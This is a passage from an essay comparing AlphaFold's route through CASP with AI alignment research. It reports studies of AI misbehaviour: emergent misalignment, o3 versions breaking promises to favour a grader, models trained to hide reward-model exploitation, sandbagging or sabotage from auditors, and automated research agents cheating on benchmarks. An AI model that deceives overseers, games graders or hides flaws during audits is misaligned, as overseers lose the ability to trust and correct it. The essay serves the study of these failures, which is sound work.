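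A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites the activations x as a sum of features:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub> d<sub>i</sub>

Here f<sub>i</sub> is the strength of feature *i*, d<sub>i</sub> is its direction, with length 1, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to minimise

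Loss = |x − x̂|<sup>2</sup> + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the use of features. For example, if λ is 0.1, a feature with a strength of 2 adds 0.2 to the loss, so using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.2. As a result, only a few features are active at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what it represents.

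The underlying idea came from universities. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field at Cornell used a similar method to explain how cells in the visual system respond to images. Small teams outside the leading AI companies then adapted it to language models. In 2022 Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture, a London start-up, published early tests. In 2023 Hoagy Cunningham, Sharkey and others applied the method to two models from Pythia, a family of small models that anyone can download. The larger had 410 million parameters.

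A few weeks after Cunningham's study, Anthropic published its own, on a single-layer network. By May 2024 it had trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers fixed that feature at a high value, the model brought the bridge into answers on unrelated subjects. Outsiders could not have done this experiment because they had no access to Claude's activations.

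Google DeepMind tried to narrow the gap. In a 2024 update, its interpretability team named scaling up sparse autoencoders as one of its two main goals. Later that year, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope, a collection of trained autoencoders for the company's open Gemma 2 models. They wrote that the cost of training a full set had limited research outside industry. DeepMind reported that Gemma Scope took about 15% as much computing as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. University groups could now study the autoencoders' features without paying for that training.

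The same team soon had doubts. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were absent from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, a much simpler method that fits one set of weights w to labelled examples:

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·x + b)</sup>)

The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority "for the moment". Seven of the eight people who wrote the post had helped build Gemma Scope, so they had good reason to hope for a better result.

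Other tests were also disappointing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between MIT and DeepMind researchers, found that simple methods could match autoencoders at tasks such as spotting poor-quality data. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that an autoencoder with a lower reconstruction error isn't necessarily more useful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features, of which the autoencoders recovered only 9%.

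These results are strong evidence against using autoencoders to detect something that researchers can already define. Unlike a linear probe, however, an autoencoder does not need labelled examples of what it should detect, so the results are weaker evidence about whether autoencoders can help researchers find something they did not know to look for. OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment partly tests that use.

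### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and six colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Betley and Evans worked at Truthful AI, a small non-profit in Berkeley, and several co-authors were at universities.

They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The team adapted these examples from an earlier paper by Anthropic researchers. They trained the model through a service that OpenAI sells, which lets customers upload examples and use the modified model but not see its weights. The training was probably cheap. If each example were 400 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), one pass through the data would cost about $60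 at the $25 per million tokens that OpenAI charged when it launched the service.

According to Nature Asia's Japanese press notice, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original rarely did. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. One such answer, to a question about its philosophical views, was that AI should enslave humanity.

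*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later study by another group, notes that the effect did not appear in control experiments where Betley's team trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seems to depend on the assistant giving flawed code to someone who has not asked for it. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

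*Nature* published the study in January 2026. In the accompanying notice, Nature Asia said it was still unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another, although OpenAI had already proposed an explanation.

That explanation appeared in June 2025, four months after the first report, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI. They first tested how general the effect was. They wrote sets of 6,000 questions in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, and the subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree.

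Wang and colleagues also produced the effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, using reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and an automatic grader scores them. The grader gave higher scores to wrong answers, so the model had no bad answers to copy. They think this suggests that training can easily produce broad misalignment, perhaps because the model already represents it.

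To look for such a representation, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most in the misaligned models, then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and measured how its answers changed. Ten features strongly influenced misalignment. The most important responded to speech by morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models.

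Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Later training on bad code or advice strengthens the characters who would write such things, and these characters also behave badly in other ways.

The toxic persona feature could also give early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training examples and found mild misalignment when 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was incorrect. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were incorrect, while the ordinary test still showed no misalignment. Training the misaligned model on secure code removed almost all the misaligned answers after 35 steps of four examples each.

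This is a success for sparse autoencoders, although Wang and colleagues point out that it was a fairly easy case. They already knew which behaviour to explain and had questions that reliably produced it, so the autoencoder only helped them find a cause of a known problem. Their misalignment rates are not comparable with the original 20%, because they used a stricter definition and a different set of questions.

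Outside researchers could do much of this work on open models. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent. By August 2026 a group at the University of Bonn had repeated the search for persona features on four open models (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Strengthening single features raised misalignment to as much as 62%. The group then searched a million web documents from an open training collection for text linked to those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

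OpenAI found the mechanism first because it could examine GPT-4o directly, but later researchers did not need that access. The Bonn group could even trace the features to public training data, while outsiders cannot inspect GPT-4o's.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI had earlier set up a much larger and more centralised project. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of aligning AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over that period.

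The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run many copies of it. The team needed ways to train a system on tasks that people cannot easily judge, search its behaviour and internal activity for problems, and test the whole procedure on deliberately misaligned models. OpenAI defined success as evidence and arguments that would convince other researchers.

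The team's best-known paper came out in December 2023. It used a small model as a stand-in for a human supervisor and a large one as a stand-in for a future system too capable for people to supervise properly. Collin Burns and colleagues trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on these imperfect labels. They measured the result as

Gap recovered = (A<sub>student</sub> − A<sub>supervisor</sub>) / (A<sub>ceiling</sub> − A<sub>supervisor</sub>)

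where A is accuracy and the ceiling is a large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scored 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, for example, the student would have recovered 60% of the gap.

GPT-4 learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 and reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This result used an extra training term that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to how companies train their models. The experiment was also only an analogy for human supervision, since a person's mistakes may differ from a small model's.

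The team also supported work elsewhere. In the same month, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for academics, non-profits and students, partly funded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The team's researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, and published this work in June 2024, after the team had ended. Tom Dupré la Tour, a co-author, later worked on the persona study.

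Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that its computing budget never came close to 20%. Managers also routinely refused the team's requests for extra graphics cards between OpenAI's quarterly budget reviews. Five of the sources, who all spoke anonymously, said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. But another said the team had been short of computing from the start. Leike said publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

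The wording of the pledge makes the shortfall hard to calculate. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or small amounts at first and most of it in the fourth year. At 5% a year, the team would have been due about 4% in its ten months. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 investigation by the *New Yorker*, puts the actual share at around 1 to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. If both percentages refer to the same total, the team got at most half of what it was due at that rate. OpenAI could have been on schedule only if it had planned to provide most of the computing later.

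Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had folded them into its wider research division. This might have brought safety researchers closer to the people building the models, but several left. By August, Fortune (2024) listed Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, both co-authors on the December paper, among further departures. Leike went to Anthropic to lead similar work, and Sutskever co-founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

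The team's failure to reach its goal is weak evidence about what a large, concentrated effort can do, because OpenAI ended the project after less than a quarter of the planned time and supplied little of the computing power it had pledged. The failure is better evidence that a company's public pledge may not protect a research team's budget. Kahn's sources said that after Sutskever left, nobody on the team had enough influence in the company to argue successfully for its share.

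### The reward-seeking study

After the Superalignment team ended, OpenAI also worked on alignment with outside organisations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader even when its users or developers want something else. Six of the eight authors worked at Apollo Research, an independent organisation in London that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and two worked at OpenAI. Alexander Meinke of Apollo proposed the research direction and Axel Højmark ran the main experiments. Jenny Nitishinskaya led OpenAI's side and did most of the training.

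A model that tries to do what its users want and one that tries to please its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. Describing a different grader in the prompt does not reliably distinguish them, because a capable model may recognise the test and respond accordingly.

The researchers therefore changed the models' information about the grader through training. They generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, which stated that the grader prefers one style of code and another party prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences reversed. If R is how often a model uses a particular style, their measure is

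Gap = logit R(grader prefers it) − logit R(other party prefers it), where logit R = ln [ R / (1 − R) ]

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents had to include a second party because a model might otherwise treat whatever the grader rewards as what users want.

OpenAI supplied four versions of its reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that did not include safety training. The team compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law in pairs. Six pairs, three features of coding style and two directions required 36 retrained models for each version, or 144 in all. Each was retrained on about 20 million tokens of documents and gave roughly 300 answers on each of 14 tests, for a total of about 600,000 answers.

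The gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late versions, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests, but results were mixed on the other two.

In another experiment, the documents said either that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

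| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version already broke the promise about as often before it had seen any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task did not make it dishonest. The other set caused the large change, and after it the model nearly always kept its word. A developer who saw only the 9% might have concluded that the model was honest.

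To check the method, the team trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party. The method mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. Redwood Research, a non-profit, supplied versions of two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that it had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one choice of coding style, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

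Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean the method had failed. The trend also comes from a single training run, and none of the versions of o3 was the one OpenAI released, so the 87% is weak evidence of how often the released model would break a promise.

Other researchers can repeat part of the study because the artificial documents are public and the team trained its versions of gpt-oss-120b through a rented service. But measuring how reward-seeking changes during training requires copies of the model saved at different points, which companies rarely share for their strongest models. A few open projects, including Pythia, publish them, but for much weaker models.

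The access grew out of an existing collaboration. Apollo and OpenAI had used the earliest and latest of the four versions in a 2025 study of how to train models not to scheme against their developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' post on OpenAI's alignment blog, says the collaboration is continuing.

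## Where the AlphaFold comparison holds for alignment and where it fails

The persona study, the Superalignment project and the reward-seeking study each used its own measure of success. CASP compared AlphaFold's results with those of its academic rivals, but no outside body compared these projects' results with anyone else's. This is the largest difference between the two fields, though it matters much less for some alignment tasks than for others.

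### What attracts a DeepMind-style team

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi tried to work out which problems DeepMind would take on next. He thought that, apart from publicity, the company looked for problems with a clear objective, a public score such as CASP's, difficulties that lay mainly in machine learning, and plenty of data covering most of the problem.

His forecasts from these conditions have held up well. He expected DeepMind to turn to protein complexes, probably to DNA as well, and to make a serious attempt at small molecules because of their commercial value. He expected some of the small-molecule work to be "entirely locked up from view". AlphaFold-Multimer, AlphaFold 3 and Isomorphic's closed system followed. He doubted that DeepMind would pursue the folding process itself, which has almost no experimental data and no obvious score, and DeepMind broke up the team without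 solving it. But the conditions describe what attracts a company as well as what makes a problem solvable, so a problem that doesn't meet them may be unattractive to DeepMind but still solvable.

AlQuraishi also thought funders should organise similar efforts on other pressing problems, and suggested parts of climate science, but he considered it short-sighted to turn all research into "many mini DeepMinds". He did not mention AI alignment, so applying his conditions to it is an extrapolation. The results differ sharply between alignment as a whole and two narrower tasks.

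| Condition | Protein structure prediction | Alignment as a whole | Reducing a known failure | Finding a planted flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear objective | Match the measured structure | No agreed definition | Lower the failure rate without losing ability | Name the flaw |
| Public score | GDT_TS | None | Public benchmarks | Share of flaws found |
| Machine learning is the main difficulty | Yes, by the late 2010s | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
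| Plentiful data | PDB and sequence databases | Few realistic examples | Yes, for common failures | Dozens of models made for the purpose |

### Alignment as a whole

CASP entrants had to match a measured structure, but alignment researchers have no such answer to check their work against. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that the target is fundamentally underspecified, and that AI systems may also change the preferences and values by which people judge them. It adds that agents trained to be aligned can still do harm collectively, so aligning each model separately would not be enough.

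*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem more narrowly, as the gap between the objective people care about and the proxy that training optimises. For example, the developers of a self-driving car want it to drive "safely and comfortably" but do not know how to express this fully as a training score. The paper proposes treating the gap as a problem of generalisation, a central topic in machine learning. If that works, alignment would meet AlQuraishi's third condition but still not the first, because measuring the gap requires some way of recognising the true objective. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers less hope for a purely technical approach and argues that alignment depends heavily on getting the concepts right.

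Even if alignment researchers agreed on a score, it would be less useful than GDT_TS was for protein structure prediction. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that ordinary AI research shows what a system can do, while alignment research has to show that nobody can make it behave in certain ways. The 0.1% of cases a system fails are therefore more informative than its benchmark score of 99.9%. AlphaFold 2 could transform its field despite five poor predictions, but that many poor decisions by a powerful AI system might outweigh everything else it did.

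A perfect test result would also leave a lot open. If a model fails with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a failure rate of 0.1% is still plausible. At that rate, a model that has 100 million conversations a day would fail in 100,000 of them. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

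Several organisations have tried to supply the missing scores. *USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement* describes a competition that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, opened in 2024, with eight prizes for new safety benchmarks. Entrants had to design benchmarks on which developers could not raise their scores just by making models more capable. *Making progress bars for alignment* announced a hackathon with a similar aim, and argued that even flawed targets, like those in capabilities research, are better than none.

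Researchers also disagree about which projects are worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a Claude model. Before any discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they talked in pairs and the team dropped judgments made without strong confidence. It reached 77% for a final set of pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. Some of the early disagreement came from misreading, and many of the proposals answered the same question, so close calls were likely. But the researchers also disagreed about how well particular techniques would work, and they had no equivalent of a crystal structure to show who was right.

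Suitable data are scarce too. The UK government's AI Security Institute asks for datasets in the list of open questions for its grant programme, the Alignment Project. It wants problems that realistically stand in for future ones and on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse. Researchers would learn little about aligning more capable systems from problems that disappear as models grow.

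### The auditing game

Some parts of alignment already have public benchmarks, which measure, for example, how often a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief or answers a disguised harmful request. Finding a flaw that nobody has described in advance is harder to score, so researchers have developed the auditing game, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another tries to find it. *Automating Auditing*, an early research proposal, traces the idea to a team at OpenAI that wanted methods for studying neural networks to catch problems reliably, without having to "get lucky".

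In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game with four human teams, the closest alignment has come to a CASP round. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) explains how the researchers prepared the model. Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that estimates how much people would like each answer. The researchers first trained their model on artificial documents describing 52 biases in such reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that end with film recommendations. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

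The researchers left a few biases out of the later training to test what the model had learned. In the 2025 replication, which used an open model, the retrained model exploited these biases too. It had therefore learned something like a general aim of scoring well with the reward model, and the auditors had to discover the aim behind its odd habits.

Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective, Samuel Marks and colleagues reported in 2025. That is encouraging, but four teams and one model are a very small sample. A team that knows the answer cannot repeat the audit, and skilled auditors are hard to recruit.

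Anthropic therefore gave the same game to AI agents, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and often fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The agents might do worse on a new game, because the researchers had also used this one to develop them. Tools for examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data were key to winning.

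The difficulty also depends on how thoroughly the researchers train the model to conceal its aim. One method was to have the model continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour. In 11.4% of samples from Anthropic's original model, the continuation revealed something about the biases, but the method almost never worked on the open copy.

Anthropic said that the lack of a standard testbed had held back research on auditing agents. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides one, made up of 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs, though this figure is somewhat generous because the agent was allowed ten guesses. Sparse autoencoders helped little, but the best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied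 texts for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

Those averages combine very different results, depending on how the researchers planted the behaviour. When they trained models on documents describing it, the best tool led to success in more than 80% of runs. When they used example conversations instead, the tool helped much less, and its benefit largely disappeared if the models had also had the stronger training against confession. Nobody knows which of these methods, if either, produces flaws like those that arise by accident.

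### Games with innocent models

In a real audit, the examiner does not know whether there is anything to find. Two later games included models without the flaw, so the examiners could also report the flaw where it didn't exist.

The UK AI Security Institute ran an auditing game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), in which examiners were given five models, two of which concealed their abilities during tests. The team that built the models was trying to mislead the examiners. The examiners classified only one model correctly in the first phase, and two in the second, when they were allowed to train the models further. Coin tosses would have classified 2.5 correctly on average. The examiners did find that training on a single correct example restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so removing the concealment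 was easier than identifying which models had it.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) got a better result with models that were easier to catch. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two innocent versions. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with the models. A researcher then had two hours to study its reports and transcripts, and classified all five models correctly.

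On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the summaries and average scores obscured these warnings. The researcher found them by reading the most suspicious conversations. This happened even though Anthropic had not trained the models to hide what they were doing.

### What planted flaws leave untested

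A protein has its structure whether or not anyone tries to predict it, and CASP could collect dozens of new targets from experimenters for each round. In an auditing game, there is an answer to find only because researchers planted a flaw in the model. Auditors might therefore do well in these games by learning how researchers plant flaws, and then miss the flaws that ordinary training produces.

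The people who run these games also know the answer, so they can recognise a correct report. When a system is more capable than its examiners, there may be nobody who can recognise one. UK AISI expects that as models grow more competent, it will become less clear whether they can be trusted not to be scheming. Its list of questions therefore includes tests of whether a model could pretend to be aligned during training and evaluation and behave differently afterwards.

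Treutlein and colleagues warn that a model attempting sabotage could behave well whenever it noticed an audit, or sabotage only when certain that it was in real use. Protein structure prediction has no equivalent problem, because a protein folds the same way whether or not it is a CASP target.

For these reasons, failure in an auditing game is more informative than success. If examiners cannot find a flaw that researchers planted with today's methods, they would probably also miss an equally well-hidden natural flaw. If they find it, they have shown only that they can find flaws of that kind.

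Games of this sort could still give alignment some of what CASP gave protein modelling. Following CASP's example, an independent body would commission new models for each round, keep their flaws secret, include some models without flaws, and appoint assessors who were not competing. Existing games do some of this. UK AISI's game was blind and had a referee, but only one team examined the models, and there were only five. AuditBench has many more models, but their planted behaviours are public.

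### The case for company leadership

AI companies have the models that most need examining. Treutlein and colleagues started from a Claude model with inside knowledge of Anthropic's code and trained it on records of how the company's staff used Claude. No outside group could have built such realistic saboteurs. When a model is closed, outsiders also need the developer's cooperation to use the tools that mattered most in the 2025 game, which read a model's internal activity and search its training data. A company can also use a successful method in its next model immediately. If progress in alignment comes from many medium-sized improvements, as AlphaFold 2's success did, a well-equipped team of engineers will find more of them.

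AuditBench weakens the argument about access somewhat, since its three best tools worked by sending text to the model and reading its output. Companies can also share access, as OpenAI did with Apollo Research for the reward-seeking study. So the need for access is a reason for companies to take part, but not necessarily to lead.

AlphaFold is also a weaker precedent for company leadership than it first appears, because DeepMind built the system but CASP tested it. Without that check, DeepMind could not have convinced the field so quickly, and might not have known how far ahead it was. A company that both develops an alignment method and decides whether it works lacks the independent test that helped make AlphaFold's success credible.

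### The case for leaving the companies

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Two weeks later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he asked researchers at those companies to leave. He argues that their safety efforts don't slow a dangerous race enough, and that they sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

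Some people with inside experience agree about the incentives. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* quotes a related complaint, that alignment work often becomes "product development in disguise".

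A poor result in an alignment test could delay an AI company's product, so the company has a reason to choose an easier test or interpret the result generously. DeepMind had no such conflict over proteins, because a poor result at CASP would have embarrassed it but not delayed a product. An AI company can also move researchers and computers from alignment to other work, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team.

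The main difficulty with leaving is that insiders have, in Bengio's own words, "vastly more information and resources" than the public. Researchers who resign give up both, while the company continues to build its models. Benton reports that many safety researchers expect less conscientious people to take their place. Open models are a partial substitute for inside access. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio says that his group benefits from them but warns that anyone can remove their safety training.

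Bengio and Benton both have an interest in the matter. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and his letter is partly an appeal for recruits. Benton was about to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks. Their account of the incentives may still be right, but it is a stronger argument for outside checks than for everyone leaving. Benton's own proposals include stricter incident reporting and independent assessments of the companies, which would be easier with cooperative people inside.

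### Focused non-profit and public teams

In 2020, the scientists Samuel Rodriques and Adam Marblestone proposed another kind of institution, the focused research organisation. It is a non-profit that employs scientists and engineers to work on one technical goal for around five years. It suits work that is too large for a university laboratory but not profitable enough for a company. Such an organisation could have much of what AlQuraishi credits for DeepMind's success without answering to shareholders.

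Bengio writes that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero in October 2026. That would pay a team of AlphaFold 2's size for about 30 years, at an estimated £5 million a year, so money for salaries need not be the obstacle. But building AI systems that compete with the leading companies' models costs far more, and critics of Bengio's plan argue that it may arrive too late to matter.

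The UK's Alignment Project gives grants to outside researchers instead of concentrating its money in one team. AlQuraishi observed in 2020 that public money for grand challenges tends to be distributed this way, and he wanted some of it to go to concentrated efforts. For alignment as a whole, distributing the money seems better at present. A focused team needs a well-defined question, and alignment researchers are still arguing about what the question is. Models also change every few months, so a goal fixed for five years could become obsolete.

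A focused team would be better suited to building the blind test. Producing new models with secret flaws for every round is a clear task that requires reliable engineering, but it brings in no revenue and leads to few first-author papers. The team would not depend entirely on the companies, since AuditBench and UK AISI both made their test models from an open one, Llama 3.3 70B. The organisers would need the companies' cooperation to test whether methods that work on open models also work on the strongest closed ones.

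### AI systems as alignment researchers

OpenAI's Superalignment team had hoped to automate alignment research. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, a former member of that team, showed in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents can already do part of the work. They chose ten problems, including deception and making up facts, that had public benchmarks. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on a small open model and shared the results with one another.

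They measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each benchmark:

Closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Each benchmark was scored by how much of the gap a method closed between the model's original score and a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which for *n* benchmarks is the *n*th root of their product. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that leaves one benchmark unimproved scores zero overall, so the agents could not succeed by concentrating on the easiest test.

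For all ten problems, the best method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size. In one experiment, the agents optimised for only one benchmark, and the result did not generalise. Variety in the benchmarks evidently mattered, much as variety in the training structures did for OpenFold.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. A fairer conclusion is that the agents can test far more ideas. Starting them from a human idea did not improve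 their results.

This changes the economics of failed ideas, which had favoured DeepMind. An agent costs about $4 an hour, so running five for 48 hours costs at most $960, before the cost of graphics cards. The team paid its human researchers $150 an hour, so eight hours of one person's time costs $1,200. Each method trained for about 30 minutes on one card, so 150 methods need 75 card-hours, or about 19 hours on four similar cards. A university laboratory could afford that and would no longer need 20 people to supply enough ideas, at least for problems that show up in small models and have good benchmarks.

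Companies keep their advantage in research on the strongest models. Chen and colleagues also used an agent to train an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, it approached the released model's scores on the ten problems, though this is weak evidence about other kinds of failure. Outsiders could not have run that experiment. The leading companies also have stronger models than those they sell, and can use them as researchers before anyone else. If better models make much better researchers, the gap between inside and outside work could widen quickly.

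So far the agents are much less useful on tasks that have no score. In the study by Baig and colleagues, the best model agreed with the researchers' preferred proposals 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models were close to chance. Choosing what to work on therefore remains largely a human task, and as experiments become easier to run, a poor choice wastes a larger share of the total effort.

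Automation also makes independent tests more important. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, such as resubmitting an unchanged method to get a luckier score or secretly using benchmark data. They could exclude these runs because they had fixed rules and a monitor that read the code. A mistaken or dishonest result would be harder to notice on a problem without a reliable score. Anthropic already uses Claude to write research code and to help assess the alignment of new models, so a flaw in one model could weaken the search for flaws in the next. An outside body that kept its own tests secret could check the results without relying on the company's models or matching its computing power.
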